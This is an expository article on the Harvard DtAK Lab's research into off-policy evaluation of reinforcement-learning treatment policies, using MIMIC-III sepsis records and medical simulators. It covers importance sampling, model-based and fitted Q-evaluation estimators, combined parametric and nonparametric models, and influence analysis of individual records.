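# The DtAK Lab's research on off-policy evaluation for safe reinforcement learning

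## The evaluation problem and the lab's 2018 study of sepsis records

The Data to Actionable Knowledge (DtAK) Lab is a computer science research group at Harvard University. Finale Doshi-Velez heads the lab and works on reinforcement learning, interpretability and probabilistic modelling, often with medical applications. Between 2018 and 2020 the lab studied off-policy evaluation using hospital records, working with clinicians and, from 2019, Emma Brunskill's group at Stanford University.

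Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results may not appear until much later. An RL algorithm produces a policy, which is a rule that specifies which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Researchers ordinarily measure how good a policy is by following it many times and averaging the results, but in a hospital that would mean treating patients by an untested rule. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the same average from records of what happened under other policies, so that researchers can reject a bad policy before it reaches a patient. "Safe" here means only that nobody deploys a policy on the strength of an untrustworthy estimate. This condition concerns the evidence for a policy, so a policy that meets it may still harm some patients.

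### Sepsis as a sequence of decisions

The lab's running example is sepsis, an infection that leads to organ dysfunction. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and must repeatedly decide how much of each to give. A dose of fluid that looks good now may harm the patient later, because excess fluid can build up in the tissues and damage organs.

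The records come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays that Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016) described in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*. It covers 38,597 adult patients treated at one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and includes vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, notes and dates of death. Staff recorded the data during routine care, so treatments were not assigned at random.

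*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) frames the treatment of 19,275 sepsis patients from this database as an RL problem. It divides each stay into four-hour intervals. The state is a summary of the patient in one interval, drawn from 47 measurements. The action is the treatment in that interval, one of 25 combinations of five fluid dose levels and five vasopressor dose levels. The reward is +100 in the last interval if the patient survives, −100 if the patient dies, and zero in all earlier intervals. One recorded step (state, action, reward, next state) is a transition, and a patient's whole sequence of transitions is a trajectory.

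The behaviour policy is the clinicians' practice, which produced the data, and the evaluation policy is the one whose value we want to know. A policy's value is the expected sum of rewards from following it, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per interval. About 21% of these patients died and the average record ran to 13 intervals, so the value of the clinicians' practice is roughly 0.95¹³ × (0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100), or about 30.

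Learned policies in this setting can make errors that a doctor would spot at once, and an evaluation method should catch them. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The data included almost no untreated patients of the same severity, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment above aggressive treatment, which had a known bad record. In another experiment, the algorithm could only decide whether to intubate, and it intubated noticeably more often than clinicians did because it had no other way to respond to a patient in need. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to the choices.

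### Three families of estimator

Importance sampling reweights the recorded trajectories so that they resemble what the evaluation policy would have produced. For a trajectory with actions a₁ … a_T in states s₁ … s_T, the weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each step:

w = [πₑ(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [πₑ(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here πₑ is the evaluation policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average, over patients, of the weight times the total reward. It converges on the evaluation policy's true value as the amount of data grows, provided the clinicians sometimes took each action that the evaluation policy might take.

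The difficulty is getting enough trajectories that match the evaluation policy. Suppose that policy is deterministic, so it always picks one action per state, and that clinicians choose the same action with probability 0.8 at each step, independently. A single mismatch makes the product of ratios zero, so the trajectory contributes nothing to the estimate. Over 13 steps, the chance of no mismatch is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5%, and each trajectory that matches throughout gets a weight of about 18 to make up for the rest. At 4 steps, 41% of trajectories still match, but at 20 steps only about 1% do. The usual remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This weighted form makes the estimate more stable but introduces some bias.

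In model-based estimation, researchers fit a model that predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, then run the evaluation policy inside the model and average the simulated results. These estimates vary little from sample to sample, but their accuracy depends on the model's accuracy.

Value-based estimators predict future reward without a simulation. The usual one, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), fits a function that predicts future reward from a state and an action. It starts from a rough guess and sets each recorded step's target to the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the action the evaluation policy would take next. It then refits the function to those targets and repeats the process until the predictions settle. FQE needs no importance weights, but it has to predict the results of actions that clinicians seldom took in comparable states. Those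 predictions are extrapolations, as they are with a fitted model.

Doubly robust estimators combine the approaches by starting with a prediction from a model or fitted function and using importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded data. Researchers now commonly compute several estimates side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for example, reports four. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends the practice but warns that agreement among estimators is only a diagnostic, because they may share faulty assumptions.

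The most serious assumption these methods share is that the state includes every confounder, meaning every factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, such as severity of illness. None of them can correct for a confounder that the state leaves out. Even a recorded confounder can distort the estimate. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) applied FQE to data from 44,894 Korean stroke patients and found an apparent gain over physicians, with a p-value of 0.0002. After Rhee removed the part of the reward that the patients' condition at admission predicted, about a quarter of the gain remained, and it was no longer statistically significant.

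### What the 2018 study found

Gottesman and colleagues split their patients at random 50 times. Each time, they learned a policy from 80% of the patients and estimated its value on the other 20% (3,855 people). For this experiment, they represented each state as one of 750 clusters of similar measurements. They compared four importance-sampling estimators and a model-based one.

The two unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The model-based estimate was stable but far too optimistic, at around 70. A value of 50 would already mean that no patient dies, and a value of 70 would also require patients to leave intensive care in half the usual time. The weighted doubly robust estimator gave plausible values and seemed to favour the learned policy over the clinicians, but it partly relies on the same optimistic model. Under the weighted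 estimator that uses no model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone scored highest.

This odd result comes from the weights. For the never-treat policy, a trajectory keeps a non-zero weight only if the patient received neither fluids nor vasopressors in any interval. Most of these patients were not very ill, and most survived. In principle, importance sampling corrects for this by giving large weights to the rare severely ill patients who went untreated, but the correction fails when the records contain almost no such patients.

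The evaluation of the learned policy relied on hardly more data. An average of 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight. Their stays averaged 3.7 intervals, compared with 13 for the whole test group, so they also represented the group poorly. The study then tested the deterministic policy closest to current practice, which always takes the clinicians' most common action in each state. This raised the number of patients with non-zero weight to 167, with stays averaging 6 intervals. That is 4.3% of the test group, close to the 5.5% in the worked example, and is about the best case for a deterministic policy.

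Some earlier studies had avoided these estimators and plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommended and the dose the patient received. The plots are U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses agree. This shape is not good evidence for the policy, because Gottesman and colleagues got the same one from a policy that picks doses at random and from one that never treats. For the never-treat policy, the difference is the dose received, and mortality rises with it because sicker patients receive more and die more often. The other policies produce similar curves because of how the study grouped doses, with one level for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses given. Most doses were tiny compared with the largest, so all but the top level sit close to zero on the plot's scale, and the recommended dose barely changes the plot.

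The learned policy was also sensitive to how the states were clustered. Using 100 clusters instead of 750, the researchers repeated the clustering from different random starting points and learned a policy each time. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

The study shows that standard estimators can rank an absurd policy first, and that the value estimate alone does not reveal the problem. It used one hospital's data and one way of setting up the problem, and the count of 25 applies to a particular policy, so the study does not show how often published policies fail. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, a short comment in *Nature Medicine*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) turned the lessons into questions for readers of RL studies. They ask whether the algorithm had every variable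 that influenced the clinicians' decisions, how many patients the evaluation actually used, and whether the policy would behave as intended in future care. To illustrate the last question, they note that a reward based on blood pressure alone could teach a policy to overdose vasopressors.

### Effective sample size, then and now

The second of those questions concerns the effective sample size, which measures how many trajectories really contribute to a reweighted estimate. The 2018 study counted the patients with non-zero weight, but most recent work uses 1/Σuᵢ², where uᵢ is patient i's share of the total weight. If 25 patients carry equal weight, both definitions give 25. If one of them carries 90% of the weight and the other 24 share the rest equally, the first definition still gives 25, but the second gives about 1.2.

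By the second measure, the problem has not improved. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several policies on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients, again with 25 actions and four-hour steps. In its system, a language model proposes treatments that resemble the clinicians' and a separately trained value function picks among them. The effective sample size was 1.9 for this system, 1.0 for a conventional RL policy, 2.1 for an untuned language model and 1.0 for a uniformly random policy. Even a network trained purely to imitate clinicians reached only 2.46, because small differences at each step multiply over a stay.

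These figures are not directly comparable with the 25 from the 2018 study, which is a count of patients with non-zero weight. A uniformly random policy gives every action some probability, so the same count here would include all 500 patients, even though a single patient held nearly 99% of the weight.

Pei and colleagues nevertheless report that their system beats clinicians, with a doubly robust value of 0.881 against 0.667 on a scale from −1 to 1. This estimate starts with an FQE prediction fitted to about 4,000 patients. Observed outcomes from other patients are meant to correct errors in that prediction, but the correction comes mostly from a couple of trajectories. The same estimator gave the random policy a value of −1.498, which is impossible on this scale. FQE alone also favours the new system, but this is weak confirmation because the doubly robust estimate already contains the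 FQE predictions. They call for prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

### Keeping policies close to recorded practice

One response to these problems is to improve the estimators or show experts which records an estimate depends on. The lab did the first in 2019, by combining a fitted model with recorded transitions, and the second in 2020. The other response is to propose only policies that the data can support. Gottesman and colleagues recommended this in 2018, writing that "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." They advised researchers to stay with actions that clinicians took often enough, and with policies fairly close to current practice. They also suggested policies that leave several actions open in each state, which keeps more weights above zero and leaves the final choice to the doctor. On this view, RL can refine existing care but will not find a remarkable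 new treatment in old records.

The lab later built the advice into an algorithm, which Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) present in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. The algorithm allows a change of treatment only if the data contain the action in that state at least N times and patients who received it did at least as well on average as patients in that state overall. States with such an action are called "decision points". In all other states, the policy defers to the clinician. This also makes evaluation easier, because the learned policy matches the clinician's in those states and the probability ratio is exactly 1.

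They use "safe" in a stronger sense in their paper, to mean doing no worse than the behaviour policy up to a stated margin. For discrete states, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most V_max/(1 − γ) × √(log(C/δ)/N). V_max is the largest possible value, γ the discount factor, and C the number of state–action pairs that appear at least N times. Earlier bounds grow with the number of all possible states and actions, so this one is much tighter when clinicians visit only a small part of the space. The bound is still loose. No policy can lose more than V_max, so the guarantee is informative only if the square root is smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95, C = 100 and δ = 0.05, N must be at least about 3,000.

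The practical evidence is more encouraging, within limits. In a simulated grid world, where true performance is known, the method improved the worst 5% of outcomes and performed as well as the other methods on average. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, Sharma and colleagues required 50 similar recorded cases before any change, and the policy deferred more than 95% of the time. Of the four methods they compared, only this one had an estimated value above the clinicians'. That value is also an off-policy estimate, so the doubts discussed earlier apply to it, though less strongly because the policy changes so little.

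A group led from Gothenburg, including Fredrik Johansson, who also co-wrote the 2018 study, took an even simpler approach. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fit a decision tree to clinicians' treatment choices. Their policy recommends the most common treatment in each branch, or one of the few most common. Doctors can read the tree and check how it groups patients. On 2,297 MIMIC-III sepsis patients, the effective sample size was 64.1 when the policy used only the most common treatment and 628.9 when it used the three most common, compared with 1.7 to 19.3 for four RL policies. The improvement over other sepsis studies is probably due in part to this study's shorter trajectories, which cover at most 24 hours.

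The estimated gain was small, with about 75 for the three-treatment policy and 72 for current practice, where 100 would mean that everyone survives. When Matsson and colleagues let the policy choose whichever of the three treatments had the best recorded outcomes, the estimate rose to 85 and the effective sample size fell to 6.9. A policy that treats at random had the highest estimate, 97.9, with an effective sample size of 1.6.

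Pei and colleagues faced the same trade-off at a second hospital, in Beijing, where they blended each candidate policy with the clinicians' estimated behaviour until the weights passed preset checks. After blending, their system's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.058, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.214 on the Boston records. The patients and the set of actions also differed, so the blending may not explain the whole drop.

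## Combining a fitted model with recorded transitions: proofs and simulator tests

In the 2018 study, importance sampling used almost none of the records, and the fitted model gave stable values that were far too high. In *Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Gottesman, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried to improve on the fitted model by using recorded transitions in its place wherever the records were close enough to the case being simulated.

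The method uses two models of how a patient changes. The parametric model is a fitted function, such as a regression or a neural network. It can make a prediction for any state and action, but if the function has the wrong form, more data will not correct it. The nonparametric model finds the recorded transition with the same action and the most similar starting state, and uses what happened next as its prediction. It is accurate where records are dense but unreliable where no similar case exists.

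Before the 2019 paper combined neighbour-based methods with models for evaluation, the lab had combined them to choose treatments. Doshi-Velez's lecture *Towards Better Healthcare with AIs Made for Human Validation* describes one such study, of HIV drug combinations in a European database of 32,960 patients. The better of two mixtures of the two methods had a doubly robust value of 12.47, compared with 9.35 for neighbours alone and 3.37 for a model alone.

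### Choosing a model at each step

Like other model-based estimators, the algorithm simulates patients under the evaluation policy and averages their discounted rewards. It starts the simulations from recorded states. Unlike other estimators, it picks one of the two models at each step and takes the next state and reward from that model. A trajectory can switch between the models any number of times.

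To pick a model, the algorithm estimates how wrong each would be at the current state x and action a. Both estimates use only recorded transitions that start within a radius C of x. For the parametric model, the estimate is its worst miss on nearby transitions with the same action:

ε̂_p = max distance(predicted next state, recorded next state)

For the nonparametric model, the estimate depends on how far away the copied case is:

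ε̂_np = L̂ × distance(x, x*)

Here x* is the starting state of the copied transition. L̂ estimates the Lipschitz constant, which measures how much the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. To compute it, the algorithm takes pairs of nearby transitions, divides the distance between their next states by the distance between their starting states, and keeps the largest ratio. If L̂ is 1.5 and the nearest recorded transition starts 0.2 away, the estimated error of copying it is 0.3. The simplest version of the method then copies that transition if the parametric model's largest error on nearby transitions is greater than 0.3. Similar formulas give the errors in predicted reward.

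A large distance C hides real differences between regions, while a small one leaves too few transitions to compare. Gottesman and colleagues set C to the parametric model's average error divided by a Lipschitz constant, both taken over the whole dataset. At that distance, copying a recorded transition should be about as inaccurate as the parametric model is on average. If no recorded transition lies within C, the algorithm uses the parametric model.

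These estimates can be too low, because the largest stretch in a finite set of records cannot exceed the largest stretch the true dynamics allow and is usually smaller. The estimates are useful for ranking the two models, but they do not give a guaranteed margin of error for the final value.

### How small errors build up

Let δ(t) be the distance between the simulated and true states at step t, and ε(t) a bound on the chosen model's error at that step. The dynamics multiply the existing gap by at most L, the true Lipschitz constant, and the model then adds its own error, so δ(t+1) ≤ L·δ(t) + ε(t). Applying this repeatedly from a shared starting state gives

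δ(t) ≤ ε(t−1) + L·ε(t−2) + … + L^(t−1)·ε(0)

Suppose the model's error is 0.1 at every step. With L = 1.2, the bound after 10 steps is 0.1 × (1.2¹⁰ − 1)/0.2, or about 2.6. With L = 0.9, it is about 0.65. After 20 steps, the two bounds are about 19 and 0.88. Early errors grow exponentially when L is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

The error in the total reward g of a trajectory follows from this:

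|g − ĝ| ≤ L_r × Σ γᵗ δ(t) + Σ γᵗ ε_r(t)

L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r(t) is a bound on the error in predicted reward. The first sum covers the error in reward from being in the wrong state, and the second covers errors in predicting the reward there. The proof compares the true and simulated paths under the same actions. The bound therefore does not include the effect of a policy that responds to the patient's state, which may choose a different treatment once the simulated patient has drifted from the true path.

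### Planning the choices

The greedy version of the method picks whichever model has the smaller estimated error at the current step. This can fail because an accurate step may lead to a region where both models are inaccurate.

Gottesman and colleagues built a small example on a two-dimensional map. Each action moves the agent one unit to the right, and the "diagonal" action also moves it up one unit. The evaluation policy takes one diagonal step and then a long run of horizontal ones, but the records contain horizontal steps only along the bottom edge. The parametric model does not distinguish between the actions, so it predicts a rise of half a unit for either one.

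The greedy version copies the first diagonal step from the records without error, which puts it one unit above the bottom edge. Copying a horizontal step from there would put it back on the edge, with an error of 1, while the parametric model's error is only 0.5. The greedy version therefore uses the parametric model at every step of the horizontal run and ends about five units too high. It would have done better to accept an error of 0.5 on the first step, move down to the edge, and then copy horizontal steps exactly.

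Monte-Carlo tree search can find such sequences. Each branch of the tree is a choice of model for one step. The search extends promising branches more often, completes each one with greedy choices, and scores it by the bound on total reward error. When it reaches its computing limit, the algorithm uses the first model in the best sequence found, then searches again at the next step. The evaluation policy still chooses the treatments.

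In the example, the error in the estimated value was 17 with planning and 39.5 with greedy choices. Used alone, the parametric model had an error of 32.5 and the nonparametric model 39, so greedy switching was worse than not switching. In a second version, the parametric model also predicted rewards badly in the later part of the map. Planning still had the smallest error, at 19.5, compared with 39 for the next best. However, the researchers gave the planner the models' true errors, which nobody has in practice, so the example supports planning but does not test the error estimates.

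### What the consistency theorem requires

An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Gottesman and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent if the records come to cover the whole space, meaning that for every state and action, the distance to the nearest recorded transition with that action shrinks to zero. They also assume that C eventually contains at least one such transition, that the parametric model is itself Lipschitz, and that the search's planning error vanishes. A variant of the proof does not need the last assumption if the greedy rule also counts reward errors.

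The nonparametric model's error is at most L times the distance to the nearest record, so it goes to zero under full coverage. The algorithm uses the parametric model only when doing so keeps the estimated error about as small, and nearby records limit how far the parametric model's true error can exceed the estimate. The error at every step therefore goes to zero, and by the bound above, so does the error in total reward.

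Hospital records often violate the coverage assumption. The 2018 study found almost no untreated patients among the most severely ill, and collecting more records under the same clinical practice would add few more.

In another example from the 2019 paper, an agent crosses a map to a goal and loses one point per step, while a wind that strengthens towards the top pushes it back. The parametric model includes the agent's own movements but not the wind. The evaluation policy takes 40 steps, so its true value is −40. The parametric model gives an estimate of −18. The nonparametric model gives minus infinity, because its simulated agent gets stuck where the records run out and never reaches the goal. The combined method gives −31, because it copies records where they exist but has to use the windless parametric model where they don't. This is much closer than either model alone, but more data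 from the same behaviour policy would not remove the remaining error. The estimate is also too optimistic, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety check, because an evaluator who required the agent to reach the goal within 35 steps would have approved this policy.

### Tests on Acrobot and simulated patients

Acrobot is a standard control problem in which a motor at the middle joint of a two-link arm must swing the tip above a set height. Gottesman and colleagues recorded 100 runs that differed only because of small changes in the starting position, then deleted all transitions that began above a chosen height. When they deleted most of the upper region, the greedy combined method matched the parametric model, a small neural network. With moderate deletions, it outperformed both the parametric and nonparametric models. With almost nothing deleted, the nonparametric model alone did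 best, probably because inaccurate error estimates led the combined method to choose the parametric model too often.

The medical tests used two published simulators. In the cancer simulator, four variables describe the tumour and the drug, and each month the policy either treats or does not. The evaluation policy treats for ten months and then stops. Each of the 500 experiments used records from only 10 simulated patients. The HIV simulator has six state variables and four treatments. The researchers trained the evaluation policy with an RL algorithm and ran 100 experiments with 5 patients each.

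They made the behaviour policies by adding random actions to the evaluation policies. The table gives the root-mean-square error, as a fraction of the true value, when the behaviour policy chose actions at random 40% of the time. In the HIV simulator, the random actions began only once the patient was near a stable state.

| Estimator | Cancer | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric model alone | 0.021 | 0.65 |
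| Nonparametric model alone | 0.027 | 0.88 |
| Combined, greedy | 0.020 | 0.64 |
| Combined, with planning | 0.019 | 0.63 |
| Importance sampling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| Doubly robust | 0.87 | 89.2 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The combined method with planning has the smallest error in both columns, but it improves only slightly on the parametric model alone. The error falls from 0.021 to 0.019 for cancer and from 0.65 to 0.63 for HIV. Gottesman and colleagues give no standard errors, so the HIV difference could be noise. An error of 63% of the true value is also too large to base a treatment decision on.

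Per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward using only the actions taken up to that point, had an error of 0.66 on HIV, almost level with the parametric model and better than the nonparametric one. Gottesman and colleagues write that all importance-sampling errors were at least ten times larger than all model-based ones, which is roughly right for cancer but wrong for HIV.

Ordinary importance sampling was also almost certain to fail in the cancer test. With two actions and 40% of choices made at random, a recorded action matches the evaluation policy with probability 0.8. Only about 0.12% of patients match at all 30 steps of the simulator, so most sets of 10 patients contain no match. The estimate is then zero, with a relative error of exactly 1.0. The test is good evidence for using models when there are very few patients, but it provides little evidence about datasets with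 thousands.

Better error estimates would help. When the researchers gave the algorithm the true errors in the cancer simulator, the planning version consistently beat every other model-based method. In the HIV simulator, the main problem was the use of Euclidean distance, which counts all six variables equally, although the reward depends mostly on the number of immune effectors. Giving that variable 20 times more weight improved the planning version's value estimates but made the simulated trajectories less accurate overall. A hospital would have to choose such weights without knowing the right answer.

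The tests make real records look easier to work with than they are, partly because the error estimates assume deterministic dynamics, where the same state and treatment always lead to the same result. Two nearly identical patients can respond differently to a drug. The ratio that defines L̂ would then be a large distance divided by a tiny one, and the algorithm would treat ordinary variation as a fault in the nearby records. Gottesman and colleagues suggest comparing distributions of next states instead, but leave this to future work.

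The other is that the recorded behaviour came from a noisy version of the policy being evaluated, so the data covered much of what that policy would do. In the HIV test, the two policies were identical for roughly the first 70 steps. Clinicians' practice may not resemble a new policy so closely.

### The lab's other estimators

A year earlier, the same groups had changed how the model is fitted. Researchers usually fit a model to minimise its average error on the records, which makes it most accurate for the patient states that are common under current practice. A new policy changes the treatment and may lead to different states. Zhao writes that models in healthcare RL generally have to stay accurate in those states.

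*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Raghu and colleagues, 2018) adds two terms to the usual fitting objective. The first gives extra weight to steps where the patient's treatment so far has matched the evaluation policy. The second penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of the state for patients who have just departed from the policy and for those still following it, so that what the model learns from one group carries over to the other.

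The extra weights depend only on the fraction of trajectories that still match at each step, so the method does not need the clinicians' action probabilities. This helps because errors in those probabilities also compound. Under a bound that Liu and colleagues derive, an importance-sampling estimate can be off by as much as 95% after 13 steps even if every estimated probability is within 5% of the truth.

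On a long pole-balancing task with 1,024 recorded trajectories, the method had a root-mean-square error of 0.41, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary model and 194.5 for importance sampling. On the HIV simulator with 50 trajectories, the gain was small, with a relative error of 0.062 compared with 0.067. Both of these relative errors are about a tenth of the HIV errors in the 2019 paper, which used 5 trajectories and a different behaviour policy. The method works only for deterministic evaluation policies, and its theory assumes coverage and no hidden confounders.

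The lab also returned to importance sampling in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced an estimator called OSIRIS. OSIRIS drops the probability ratios for states where the choice of action makes no difference to the expected future reward, because those ratios add noise without correcting anything. If the irrelevant states are known, the estimate remains unbiased. In practice, OSIRIS has to find them with a statistical test, and it treats a state as irrelevant unless the test shows otherwise.

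Shen and colleagues tested OSIRIS on a grid where the agent wanders for a variable time before its important choices. With 25 trajectories, OSIRIS reduced the error of ordinary importance sampling from 6.9 to 3.6. But its average estimate was 1.3, while the true value was about 4.3, so it had replaced much of the noise with bias. When they reduced the wandering, weighted importance sampling had an error of 2.7, compared with 3.7 for the weighted version of OSIRIS. Small datasets make the bias worse. If the test finds no relevant states, every ratio becomes 1 and the estimate is the average outcome under current practice. In a hospital, a harmful policy could then appear as good as the clinicians' own.

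### Checking simulation against reweighting

Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues (2025) also tried to limit compounding error in simulation. In *STITCH-OPE*, they trained a diffusion model, a generative model that turns random noise into realistic data, to produce short stretches of a trajectory in one pass. They joined the stretches end to end, which left fewer points where one prediction feeds into the next. The method reduced errors on standard control and robotics benchmarks, but Goli and colleagues did not test it on patient records.

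In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals. Their system simulates the results of several candidate treatments, recommends the best, and plans again when new measurements arrive. They used weighted per-decision importance sampling and simulations in the generative model to evaluate the system on sepsis patients. They consider neither method sufficient alone and treat agreement between the two as stronger evidence.

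Importance sampling and simulation agreed only in part. Under importance sampling, the new system and a conventional RL policy both scored above the clinicians, but the confidence intervals for the system and the RL policy overlapped. In simulation, the system was clearly better than the RL policy. The evidence for that advantage therefore depends on the simulator, which is closely related to the model the system uses for planning. Pickard and colleagues tried to separate the two by planning with a version of the model saved 40% of the way through training and scoring with a later version. The advantage held, but both versions were trained on the same records and could share the same errors.

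One of Pickard and colleagues' own tests suggests that their simulator is biased. When they added more vasopressor doses to the simulated records of very ill patients, predicted mortality rose from 49% with one dose to 73% with ten, probably because sicker patients receive more vasopressors. When they added steroid doses, predicted mortality fell from 38% with one dose to 12% with twenty, perhaps partly because only patients who survive long enough can receive many doses. When asked to minimise deaths, the system recommended more steroids than clinicians gave. The researchers count this in its favour, because clinical trials suggest that steroids probably reduce deaths from sepsis, but a biased simulator would lead to the same recommendation.

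Reweighting cannot always be used as a check. In the Korean stroke study, Rhee found an effective sample size of 0.21%, about a fiftieth of the minimum required for importance sampling, and had to rely on FQE.

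## Finding the records an estimate depends on: exact calculation and simulated patients

A hospital still has to decide whether to trust an estimate, even when the estimator is more accurate. The usual safeguard is a confidence interval or an error bound. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) argue that this is not enough for hospital records. Many bounds are too wide to be useful, because a dataset contains limited information whichever estimator is used. The bounds also depend on assumptions, such as the absence of hidden confounders, that nobody can verify from the data alone. The researchers therefore propose finding the few records that an estimate depends on most and asking a clinician whether those records are believable.

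### Measuring influence

The total influence of a transition j is the change in the estimated value of the policy when j is removed from the data:

Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂

The individual influence Iᵢⱼ is the same change measured at one recorded state and action:

Iᵢⱼ = q̂₋ⱼ(xᵢ, aᵢ) − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)

Here q̂(x, a) is the estimated future reward from taking action a in state x and following the evaluation policy afterwards. The total influence is the average of the individual influences over patients' first transitions, counting only those in which the clinician did what the evaluation policy would have done. The normalised influence is |Iⱼ|/|v̂|. In their experiments, Gottesman and colleagues flag any transition where this exceeds 5%.

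Whether a record crosses that threshold depends on how researchers score outcomes. Suppose an estimated 79% of patients survive, and removing one record lowers the estimate to 77%. If survival scores +100 and death scores −100, the estimated value without discounting falls from 58 to 54, or by 6.9%, so the check flags the record. If death scores 0 instead, the value falls from 79 to 77, or by 2.5%, and the check does not flag it.

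### How removing one record changes the estimate

Most of the paper applies the check to fitted Q-evaluation. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced FQE to test whether a learned policy would respect limits, such as keeping a simulated car in its lane. In round k of the repeated fitting, each recorded transition has the target

y = r + γ Qₖ₋₁(x′, πₑ(x′))

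where r is the recorded reward, x′ the next state, πₑ(x′) the evaluation policy's action there and Qₖ₋₁ the function from the previous round. Each round carries information about rewards one step further back, so after enough rounds the value at a patient's first state reflects the whole stay.

In the nearest-neighbour version, the fitted value at a state and action is the average target of all recorded transitions that start within a fixed distance and have the same action. Removing a transition changes such an average directly. If a state has three neighbours with targets 0, 0 and 9, its value is 3. Without the 9, the value is 0. In general, removing transition j changes an average over Nᵢ neighbours by

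(q̂ᵢ − yⱼ) / (Nᵢ − 1)

which gives (3 − 9)/(3 − 1) = −3 here, as it should.

The change also reaches patients who were never near the removed record but might later arrive there. Suppose another transition, k, leads to the state whose value has just fallen by 3. With γ = 0.95, the target of k falls by 2.85, and so does every average that includes k, in proportion to k's share. To keep track of this, Gottesman and colleagues write all the estimated values as a matrix Φ times the list of recorded rewards. The entry Φᵢₖ is the amount by which the value at i rises if the reward in transition k rises by 1. The effect on i through k is then

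γ Φᵢₖ × (q̂′ₖ − yⱼ) / (N′ₖ − 1)

where q̂′ₖ is the estimated value after transition k and N′ₖ is the number of neighbours behind it. If Φᵢₖ is 0.25, the value at i falls by about 0.7. Adding these effects over every such k, plus the direct effect, gives the individual influence. If j is the only neighbour, the estimate after k drops to zero. (The published formula has a plus sign for this case, but the text makes clear that the value is lost.)

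These formulas, which Gottesman and colleagues describe as exact, are exact only if no chain of neighbours leads back to the removed record, because they use the matrix Φ from the full data. For example, suppose a state has two records. One has no reward and returns to the same state, while the other has a reward of 1 and ends the trajectory. With γ = 0.5, the estimated value is 2/3, and removing the second record reduces it to 0, but the formulas predict a fall of only 4/9. Hospital data may well contain such loops, because stable patients can stay in similar states for many steps. Researchers can refit FQE without each flagged record to get its true influence, but they will still miss any influential record that the formulas put below the threshold.

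### Linear models, importance sampling and cost

FQE can also use a linear function, q̂(x, a) = ψ(x, a)ᵀw, where ψ is a list of D features and w their weights. The least-squares solution is w = C⁻¹Ψᵀr, where the rows of Ψ are the recorded features and C is a D × D matrix. Removing transition j changes C to

C − ψⱼψⱼᵀ + γψⱼψ′ⱼᵀ

where ψ′ⱼ contains the features of the next state and the evaluation policy's action there. Both changes are rank-one matrices, meaning a column vector times a row vector, and a standard identity (the Sherman–Morrison formula) gives the new inverse from the old one without refitting. Here a single removal shifts the weights and so changes the estimate everywhere, including for patients quite unlike the one removed.

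Importance sampling works with whole trajectories, so its influence is that of removing a patient. For weighted importance sampling, the formula is

Iⱼ = wⱼ / (W − wⱼ) × (v̂ − gⱼ)

where wⱼ is the patient's weight, W the sum of all weights and gⱼ the patient's total reward. Influence therefore depends both on how much weight a patient carries and on how far that patient's outcome is from the estimate. A patient with 90% of the weight moves the estimate by nine times that distance.

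Without such formulas, analysing N transitions would require N new fits. For the nearest-neighbour version, computing every influence takes time proportional to N times the number of starting transitions, which is less than the original evaluation takes. For the linear version, Gottesman and colleagues put the computation at order ND³, compared with ND² for the evaluation. The calculation is manageable partly because the records are fixed. When an agent is learning by trial and error, removing one experience also changes the data it collects later, and *RL-IF* (2026) offers only a first-order approximation of the combined effect.

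### From influence to a diagnosis

If no transition's influence exceeds the threshold, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the evaluation appears reliable, insofar as low influence is a sign of stability. They stress that "there could be many other ways in which OPE could fail."

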